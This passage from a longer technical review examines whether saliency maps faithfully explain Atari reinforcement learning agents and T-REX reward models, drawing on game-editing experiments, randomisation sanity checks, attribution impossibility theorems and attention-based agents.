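The claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The saliency map supports only the first part, that the bricks are salient. Showing that the agent identifies the tunnel and aims the ball at it requires other evidence.

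They changed the games using ToyBox, a set of Atari games rewritten for experiments (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, *Toybox*, 2019). It contains Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game, export its state, edit that state and resume play, which the standard Atari software didn't allow. The copies aren't exact because the original source code is unavailable, but agents trained on the ToyBox versions of Breakout and Amidar performed about as well as agents trained on the originals.

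Atrey and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one agent on Breakout and another on Amidar. They drew gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. Object maps are made by masking one whole object at a time.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In one Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel in the wall, which seems to fit the popular idea that strong agents aim at tunnels. If that idea is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the wall moves and stay nearly as bright.

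The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They concluded that the salience depended heavily on location and that the tunnel alone didn't explain it.

This is good evidence against reading the map as "the agent sees a tunnel". It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because a tunnel's effect on the next move could reasonably depend on where it is. Tosch and colleagues tested aiming directly, with an agent trained by PPO. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and measured how long the agent took to hit the last brick.

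The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly. It was somewhat slower with the column to the left and a few bricks in the upper left, and took about equally long with everything else. An agent that could aim at any tunnel should have produced a more symmetrical pattern. The researchers also saw the ball going to the same places whatever the wall looked like. So the agent seems to have learned a habit that opens tunnels in one part of the wall, and a saliency map highlighting that part could easily be mistaken for evidence of a general strategy.

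### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The agent's saliency maps were often as bright over the displayed score as over the player. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to tell where it was in a memorised route.

The researchers tested this by changing the score in four ways:

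- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it at every step

These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in an unaltered game. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 with the fixed score to 0.274 with the resets. Even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps, and between 0.261 and 0.286 for the gradient maps with reported values.

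The paper's main text describes these correlations for object maps as insignificant in all but one case, but its appendix reports three of the four as clearly significant. The conclusion still holds, because a weak correlation can be significant when it comes from about 1,000 time steps. The correlations may even be too high. When an agent died early, the researchers counted its saliency as zero for the remaining steps while its reward stopped growing, so deaths alone could make the two fall together.

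The map correctly highlighted the score, since changing the display changed how well the agent played. But the map looked much the same whether the digits were helping the agent or leading it to an early death. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the agent had a lookup table. Editing the game's state can still produce unfamiliar images. In normal play, the score never drops to 0 in the middle of a game or counts down from 3,000, so the agent may have played worse partly because the numbers were strange.

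### Enemies in Amidar

While watching the maps, the researchers thought enemies looked brighter when they were close to the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To test this, they recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again.

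The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency for each of the five enemies. A negative number means that closer enemies were brighter.

| Enemy | Object maps, recorded play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, recorded play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
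| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The figure of −0.298 is probably a misprint for about −0.030, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it.

In recorded play, enemy 4 was brighter on the object maps when it was closer, and on the blur maps all five enemies were. The initial impression Atrey and colleagues had was therefore partly right, and their statement that saliency and distance were clearly uncorrelated even in recorded play is too strong.

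But the pattern almost disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies directly. With object maps, none of the five effects was distinguishable from zero. With blur maps, only enemy 1, which had the most data, showed a weak effect in the expected direction (p = 0.01). Something else must have produced most of the pattern in recorded play. For example, enemies may tend to be close at points on the agent's usual route where its choice of direction matters most. This is a stronger reason to change the game than the paper gives, because the recorded correlations alone would have been misleading.

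The ToyBox experiments suggest why distance mattered so little. Amidar's enemies appear to move in fixed loops, so an agent can survive by memorising the loops. Tosch and colleagues placed the enemies close to the player and changed how they moved. The agent initially escaped with a jump button that lets it pass enemies. Without the button, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their usual loops.

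### A sensible map of Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) give the clearest later example in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Maps of their Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect of a good player. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

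The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. The agents had apparently learned to position themselves by the opponent's paddle more than by the ball. The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered, but not that the agents couldn't return the ball without it.

Hiding the opponent also made the game look unfamiliar, which might alone have confused the agents. Two other results make this explanation less likely. Performance also dropped when the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after returning the ball, and agents of a different design, which never received the opponent's position, learned to play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent.

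In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on changed versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier for people or keep them equally hard. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. They argue that changing the environment is the only way to demonstrate such shortcuts explicitly. This seems roughly right for ordinary neural networks, although Delfosse and colleagues first noticed the Pong problem by reading the rules of an agent they had designed to be readable.

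### Can maps be measured systematically?

One reply to these criticisms is that researchers have misused maps by picking a few frames and telling a story about them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) presents a more disciplined procedure, designed partly in response to Atrey and colleagues. It converts the maps to numbers, compares agents under controlled conditions, tracks the numbers through training, relates them to behaviour and repeats the main results with other saliency methods.

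The numbers come from labelling every pixel by the object it belongs to. In its simplest form, the saliency of object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \sum_{p \in o} S_p(x)$$

where $S_p(x)$ is the normalised brightness of pixel $p$ on the map of observation $x$, and $X$ is a fixed set of 50 observations. The main results use a version of this measure for layer-wise relevance propagation. Because the observations stay the same throughout training, any change in $h$ must come from the network.

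The best results are for Breakout, where the researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. At the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at times, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which none of the agents relied on much, had no measurable effect.

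DQN and QR-DQN store past play and reuse it many times in training. When the researchers varied the size of this store for DQN, larger stores led to more saliency on the bricks and made the agent less resistant to the colour change. This experiment is more convincing than the comparison between algorithms, which differ in many other ways.

They also used the custom Pong game in which agents kept attending to a second ball that earned them nothing. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, the agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

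The third experiment is less persuasive. A simulated arm had to press buttons, and the maps suggested that it relied more on sensing its own joints than on seeing the buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to them (p = 0.009), which the researchers interpret as a sign that the original agents had overfitted. But the agents with moving buttons performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in which inputs they had learned to use. A repeat with gradient maps showed the same trend but was inconclusive. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would have tested the overfitting directly.

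This procedure deals well with the complaint about subjectivity, because nobody has to decide whether a patch looks bright and the brick experiment tested a prediction that could have failed. It doesn't address the complaint that maps fail to show how the network uses an object. The bricks' 60% share is consistent with an agent that aims at tunnels, one that counts bricks, and one that has only memorised what walls look like. The colour test shows that the bricks' appearance matters, but it doesn't separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that object labels may miss relations such as distance, which the Amidar claim was about.

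Saliency measurements also depend on the method and on how objects look. In custom Pong, gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. Doubling the size of the ball raised its share of the saliency before the agent had learned anything. Tests on randomised networks examine the effect of appearance more closely. Comparing agents on identical pictures avoids much of the difficulty, but comparing two objects in one picture does not.

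### Running the same test on a reward model

All these experiments tested policies, and the results for particular agents don't carry over to reward models. For example, a Breakout agent's failure to follow a tunnel is not evidence of whether a T-REX reward model responds to bricks. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary and emphasize the method.

The method also works well on reward models, and is in some ways easier to use on them. When an experimenter edits a game for an agent, the agent acts differently, reaches different situations and may die early, so the effects of the edit accumulate. A reward model takes no actions, so the experimenter can show it the same moment with and without the edit and compare the two outputs. The hand-made tests of the gridworld reward worked this way.

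The form of the claim needs one change, because a reward model has no behaviour of its own. Its predicted reward takes that place. For the T-REX map of Breakout, the claim could be that the bricks are salient, so the model has learned how much of the wall is gone, resulting in a higher predicted reward for each missing brick. Nobody seems to have tested this, but ToyBox would make it fairly simple:

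1. Record ranked games in ToyBox and train the reward model on them, with the score and lives masked as Brown and colleagues did. A model trained on the original game might react to small differences in how ToyBox draws the screen.
2. Choose a few hundred moments from the whole range of predicted rewards, instead of only the highest and lowest.
3. Go back to the start of each four-frame observation, edit the state and replay the same actions, so that all four frames agree. Discard any case in which the edit changes the path of the ball.
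4. Record whether the predicted reward rises or falls and by how much, before and after the sigmoid. Compare this with how much the reward normally varies between frames.

The edits should give different results under different explanations of the map:

| Edit | If the model tracks how many bricks are gone | If it tracks bricks in certain columns | If it tracks only the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the wall from left to right | Little change | Change | No change |
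| Remove one brick far from the ball | Rise | Change only in those columns | No change |
| Move the ball, keep the wall | Little change | Little change | Change |

A real model could combine all three. The mirrored wall result is also harder to interpret if the recorded agents nearly always broke through on one side. A hole on the other side would then be rare in the training data, and the output might change only for that reason.

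The same set-up could show whether the model discourages finishing a level. The experimenter would compare a wall with one brick left to a complete new wall, keeping the ball and paddle in the same places.

ToyBox doesn't include Pong, but researchers can change the original game by overwriting its memory while it runs. *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to change colours, speeds and the opponent's movements this way, and Blüml and colleagues count more than 224 variations of over 33 games in their later paper. A useful test of the T-REX Pong reward model would compare its output with the ball in the middle of the court, just past the opponent's paddle and just past the agent's own. The output should be highest with the ball past the opponent's paddle if the model rewards winning points, and with the ball in the middle of the court if it rewards long rallies.

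A surprising output on one edited frame could be harmless potential shaping, so the experimenter should also add up the predicted rewards over short stretches of play starting from each edited frame. If the totals are still higher for the wrong outcome, the next step is to train a new agent on the reward and see whether it pursues that outcome.

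## Randomised networks and mathematical limits

Editing a game tests a claim about one network. Researchers can also test the method that draws the maps by applying it to a trained network and to one with random weights. If the two maps look much the same, they can't explain what the trained network has learned.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. In the model randomisation test, they drew a map of a trained image classifier, replaced the weights in its top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and drew the map again. They then did the same to each layer below in turn, until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

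The data randomisation test compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The second network was trained until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures it did no better than chance.

The table summarises the results for a large classifier of photographs and several smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

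| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The derivative for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | A gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Roughly, the pixel's brightness times its gradient | Mixed: the signs changed, but the maps looked similar |

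The outline of a bird remained visible in integrated gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed values no longer correlated with the originals. Someone looking at a map of absolute values could easily have missed that the network was broken.

The multiplication by brightness explains this, and it matters for games with black backgrounds. For example, suppose two reward models each compute a weighted sum of the brightness of four pixels, where two show background (both 0), one shows a ball (1) and one shows a paddle (0.8).

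| | Background | Background | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model: weight | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Random model: weight | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trained model: absolute brightness × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Random model: absolute brightness × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both maps are bright only over the ball and paddle. Covering one pixel at a time with black gives exactly the same numbers, so occlusion maps like those of T-REX have the same problem.

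Shuffling the labels would be an especially useful check on the T-REX maps. This means training a second reward model on the same clips but choosing the "better" clip in each pair at random. If the second model's Breakout map is also brightest over the bricks, bright bricks are not evidence that the first model learned anything about scoring.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The two looked very similar for some methods, particularly guided backpropagation. The way convolutional layers work partly explains this. In a network with one such layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random. A viewer who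 sees the outline of a relevant object may mistake the map for an explanation of the network's output.

Michaud and colleagues tried Guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on their reward models and dropped both because they performed poorly. These results support dropping Guided Grad-CAM but are less clear about integrated gradients.

### Problems with the randomisation tests

The randomisation tests give different results from another common way of judging maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-rated regions in each map, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation beat both gradients and integrated gradients by a wide margin, although it does badly on the randomisation tests.

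One reason for the disagreement is that noise does well in the randomisation tests. A map of random speckles, redrawn with new speckles, has nothing in common with the old one, so it seems to have responded strongly to the change in weights. The similarity measure SSIM, which both groups used, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor small. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, and this may be part of why they pass.

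The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a newly randomised unit.

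Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network had hardly changed, so a faithful map should hardly have changed either. The T-REX networks have no skip connections, so they shouldn't have this problem.

Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right. Their alternative is also imperfect, because its results depend on how the researcher alters the regions.

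The choice of task also affects whether a method passes the test with a random network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to identify each. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed. When a picture contains only one object, a good method may have little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

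The same design would suit reward models. Two models could learn from the same Seaquest recordings, the first with rewards for shooting enemies and the second with rewards for collecting divers. A useful mapping method should highlight enemies for the first model and divers for the second.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the intended task.

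### Redundant inputs

Every value in an occlusion map comes from running the network, so the map depends on the weights, but it can still fail to show something that determines the reward.

Suppose a reward model can detect progress in Breakout from the score display, $a$, or from the gaps in the wall, $b$, and computes $r = \max(a, b)$. Late in a game, $a = b = 1$ and the reward is 1. Hiding either one alone leaves the reward at 1, since $\max(0, 1) = \max(1, 0) = 1$, so the occlusion map is blank for both. Hiding both lowers the reward to 0.

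A researcher who hid only the score would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. The mistake matters because the model would give full reward to anything that changed the score display, even with the wall intact.

Shapley values are nonzero here because they also count an input's effect when other inputs are hidden. But models that work differently from this one can have the same Shapley values. In the table, $a = b = 1$ and a hidden input counts as 0.

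| Reward | Hide $a$ | Hide $b$ | Hide both | Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$: either is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$: each counts for half | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(a,b)$: both are needed | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Masking the inputs individually and together distinguishes all three models, but it is hard to know which inputs to combine. A blur map with 256 positions has 32,640 pairs, and three or more regions might carry the same information. It is more practical to list the places where a game displays progress and mask those together.

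Redundancy also makes maps unstable from one training run to the next. If two inputs, $a$ and $b$, carry nearly the same information, one network may rely more on $a$ and an equally accurate one more on $b$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking must put $a$ first for one network and $b$ first for the other, while a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

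In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated, so reward models trained from different starting points could easily differ in which one they weight more heavily, and their maps could still all be accurate. A researcher who wants to know about one model should accept that the ranking varies between models, since an average over many models may not describe any of them.

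### Objects the colour of the mask

The T-REX patch couldn't show the effect of the gaps in the Breakout wall, because they were the same colour as the patch. A patch of another colour would miss objects of that colour instead. Suppose a reward model gives more reward for dark pixels where the wall stands, perhaps because it has learned to reward gaps. At each of these pixels it computes $1 - x$, where $x$ is the brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

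| What the pixel shows | Brightness | Change with a black mask | Change with a grey mask (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the wall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grey brick | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| White ball | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The model seems to respond to the bricks and ignore the gaps when the mask is black, and to do the opposite when it is grey. Its rule is the same in both cases, and the gradient is −1 for all three pixels.

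This failure is easier to fix than redundancy. Drawing each map twice, with a different mask colour each time, just doubles the computing time, and any object that appears in only one of the two maps is worth checking.

### Five methods on four Atari games

The colour of the mask also made a large difference in a benchmark on real agents. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on Ms Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout:

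- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of one colour over the screen.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE applies many random masks and averages the outputs from those that left a given pixel visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a simple model to the results.
- SARFA looks for changes that affect the chosen action in particular, rather than all actions together.

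The agents were deep Q-networks. For each action, these networks output a Q-value, which is the total reward they predict if the agent takes that action next. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and used the best ones that took no more than about three seconds per map. They then tested each method on 1,000 screens per game.

Most methods passed the model randomisation test. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles didn't help, but measuring only the effect on the chosen action did. The original formula adds up changes across all the outputs, so it mostly reflects that something changed. A reward model has a single output, so this problem shouldn't affect the blur maps of Michaud and colleagues.

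To test whether the maps were faithful, the researchers covered the whole screen, either with black or with random noise. They then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, starting with those the map rated highest. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

The table gives the average areas for Q-values. The two sets of occlusion maps differ only in the colour of the patch. The random maps are a baseline with no information about the agent.

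| Game | Black test: black patch | Black test: grey patch | Black test: random map | Noise test: black patch | Noise test: grey patch | Noise test: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |

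On the black test, maps made with a black patch scored well above random maps in every game, while those made with a grey patch scored slightly below random. On the noise test, the grey patch did better in three games, and the black patch did worse than random in Ms Pacman and Frostbite. Scores for maps made by blurring also depended on the type of test. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows only how sensitive an agent is to one kind of change.

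A high score may also reflect the network's odd outputs for unnatural pictures more than the quality of the map. The researchers divided each Q-value by the Q-value for the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. If the areas under the curves are averages over the steps, as their size suggests, an area of 5.65 means that the Frostbite agent gave many partly covered screens a much higher value than the complete one.

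The best method also depended on the quantity being explained. Occlusion Sensitivity did best for the Q-value, which includes how good the situation is overall. SARFA was generally better for the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. None of the SARFA maps that the researchers examined highlighted the score, whereas the other methods regularly did. This makes sense because the score reflects how well a game is going but gives little information about which way to move. A reward model may therefore still depend on the score even if a policy map doesn't highlight it.

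In the journal version, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) add a reason for testing the methods by computer. When an experiment refutes a claim someone has drawn from a map, either the map or the person's reading of it may be wrong, and the experiment often can't show which.

### Why some attributions do no better than guessing

Tuning can't remove every failure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods with two particular properties can be uninformative about how a network responds to a changed input. An attribution $\Phi_j$ is the number a method gives to feature $j$.

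Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the input $x$ and its average output for a baseline, such as an all-black picture:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbf{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then the attribution for feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

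Now suppose someone wants to know whether the reward rises or falls when the ball moves slightly to the right. They see only the attribution and may use any rule they like to decide. Let specificity be the chance that they correctly answer "rises", and sensitivity the chance that they correctly answer "falls", each for the model on which they do worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

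Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. Both strategies reach the limit without using any information about the network, and no rule based on the attribution can do better.

The theorem also requires a baseline that isn't confined to the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and a class of models flexible enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

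The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Let $x$ be the ball's position, now at 1, with a baseline at 0. Completeness leaves no choice: the attribution must be $f(1) - f(0)$. Take two models:

- The rising model is $f(x) = x$. Its attribution is $1 - 0 = 1$.
- The falling model climbs in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then follows $f(x) = 2 - x$. Its attribution is also $1 - 0 = 1$.

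Moving the ball from 1 to 1.05 raises the reward to 1.05 in the rising model and lowers it to 0.95 in the falling one. Nobody could use the attribution to tell the two models apart. The function can take whatever values between the baseline and the neighbourhood of interest give the required total. In a model with many features, linearity allows the same construction for one feature without the others affecting its attribution.

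This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved than the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they may understate how well the methods work for whole objects, such as a ball or an enemy.

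### Gradients and the T-REX maps

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are linear but not complete. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 2, while the output differs by 6 from its value at a baseline of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients always correctly indicate whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, but can fail for larger changes.

The T-REX maps have neither property. If the reward is 2 for a ball minus 1 for an enemy, the absolute changes from hiding each object separately add up to 3, but hiding both changes the reward by only 1, so the map isn't complete. It isn't linear either, because each patch covers nine pixels. If the reward is the brightness of one white pixel, hiding any of the nine patches that cover it changes the reward by 1, and the map gives the pixel 9. If the reward also subtracts the brightness of a white pixel right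 beside it, six of those patches cover both pixels and their effects cancel, so the map gives the first pixel only 3, although its own part of the reward is the same.

The theorem doesn't cover these maps, but that doesn't make them informative about changed inputs. A T-REX map depends on the reward model's output for one observation and its almost 27,000 masked versions. None of those images shows the ball in a different place, so two reward models could agree on all of them, and have identical maps, yet disagree about whether the reward should rise or fall when the ball moves. Colouring the map differently wouldn't help, because the colours would still be based on the same outputs.

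### Querying the model directly

The constructive part of the paper follows from this. Someone who wants to know what happens when the ball moves can decide how far it should move, move it, and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for testing whether a feature matters. Assume that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. To detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, try $n$ random values of the feature and report an effect if any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$ (the paper's version of the question sets the unaltered output at 0). This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect, and it finds a real effect with probability at least

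$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five tries give a 92% chance. A less smooth model with $L = 100$ needs about 575 tries for a 90% chance. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features varied at once. Varying ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 tries at $L = 1$, according to the paper. In practice, $L$ is hard to know for a neural network, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what increases the number of tries than as a guarantee.

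It is therefore more useful to test how a reward model responds to one meaningful quantity than to many individual pixels. Suppose a researcher suspects that the T-REX model for Enduro uses the odometer. The runs needed for a single T-REX map would be enough to test 27 different odometer readings on each of 1,000 frames. The results would show whether a higher reading raises the reward, by how much, and in what share of frames. Because other signs of progress may carry the same information, the researcher could repeat the test with them hidden.

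The theorem doesn't count against using a map to choose what to query.

### A game console with known answers

Another response to these limits is to test explanation methods on a system whose workings people already know. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that gradients can pass from the screen's pixels back to the game's memory and program code. Their versions exactly reproduce the screen and memory of an established emulator on all 64 supported games. If a method attributes a sprite's position to a certain byte of memory, a researcher can look up whether that byte controls it.

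They were following a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience tools to a simulated microprocessor of the type used in the Atari. The tools revealed structure that looked meaningful but did not show how the chip was organised.

So far, Maier and colleagues have mainly shown that the approach is feasible, with a qualitative study of how the joystick affects the screen. The console's operations are discrete steps without natural derivatives, so its gradients come from a smoothed approximation, and a saliency method might disagree with them because of the smoothing. The console is also not a trained network, so a method that correctly traces a sprite to its byte in memory could still go wrong on a reward model with redundant inputs.

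Small reward models built by hand would be a closer test. One could reward missing bricks, another could use the score, and a third could take the maximum of the two. A researcher could then check which methods distinguish the three models. No one seems to have published either this test or the randomisation tests for the saliency maps of Atari reward models.

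## Attention weights inside the network

A network uses attention weights to calculate its output, so they can be mapped without masking or altering the image. However, a region can have a large weight and add nothing to the output. The T-REX "attention maps" do not contain attention weights.

### How softmax attention works

The network divides the picture into regions and computes two lists of numbers for each region $i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It also computes a query $q$, a list as long as each key. The better a region's key matches the query, the more weight the region gets:

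$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values.

Suppose a toy reward model for Seaquest has three regions, and each value is a single number.

| Region | Match $q \cdot k_i$ | Weight $a_i$ | Value $v_i$ | Weight × value |
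|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Diver | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Shark | 0 | 0.09 | −3 | −0.27 |

The predicted reward is 0.22. A map of the weights would be brightest over the score display, whose content adds nothing to the reward. The shark has the smallest weight but takes away more than half of what the diver adds. The map can't show that the shark lowers the reward, because the weights are always positive.

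The last column is also incomplete, though it looks like a better explanation. If the score display were removed from the calculation, its weight would go to the diver and the shark, and the reward would rise from 0.22 to 0.66. The display affects the output by reducing the weight on the other two regions, not through anything it shows.

In a real network, each value is a long list of numbers that later layers process further, so there is usually no simple last column to print. Earlier layers may also have mixed information from neighbouring regions into each value, so the highlighted region may not be where the information came from.

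### Agents with an attention bottleneck

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built agents that receive the screen only through attention. The first layers turn each Atari frame into a grid of 27 by 20 regions. Four attention heads, each with its own query, then reduce the grid to four weighted averages. The part of the network that picks actions gets these averages, the queries, and the previous action and reward, but not the grid.

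Averaging over the whole screen would lose the positions of objects, so the researchers add a numerical encoding of location to every key and value. This also lets them split each weight into a part due to what a region contains and a part due to where it is, which occlusion maps can't do. In Enduro, one head mostly attended to a fixed area in front of the player's car, while another switched to tracking cars by their content once they appeared.

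Across 57 games, the agents with the attention bottleneck had a median score of 407.1% of the human level, compared with 284.5% for a similar agent without attention. But results varied a lot between games. In Chopper Command, the attention agent reached 12.3% and the other agent 5,885.2%.

In this design, a region with almost no weight in any head can hardly affect the action on that step, except through information that earlier layers have already spread to other regions. Mott and colleagues tested this by setting to zero every weight below a tenth of its head's largest weight. The agents played Breakout, Ms Pacman, Seaquest and Space Invaders about as well as before, so they didn't need the low-weight regions. The test doesn't show whether they needed all the high-weight regions, because those kept their weights. Removing the high-weight regions one at a time would have tested that.

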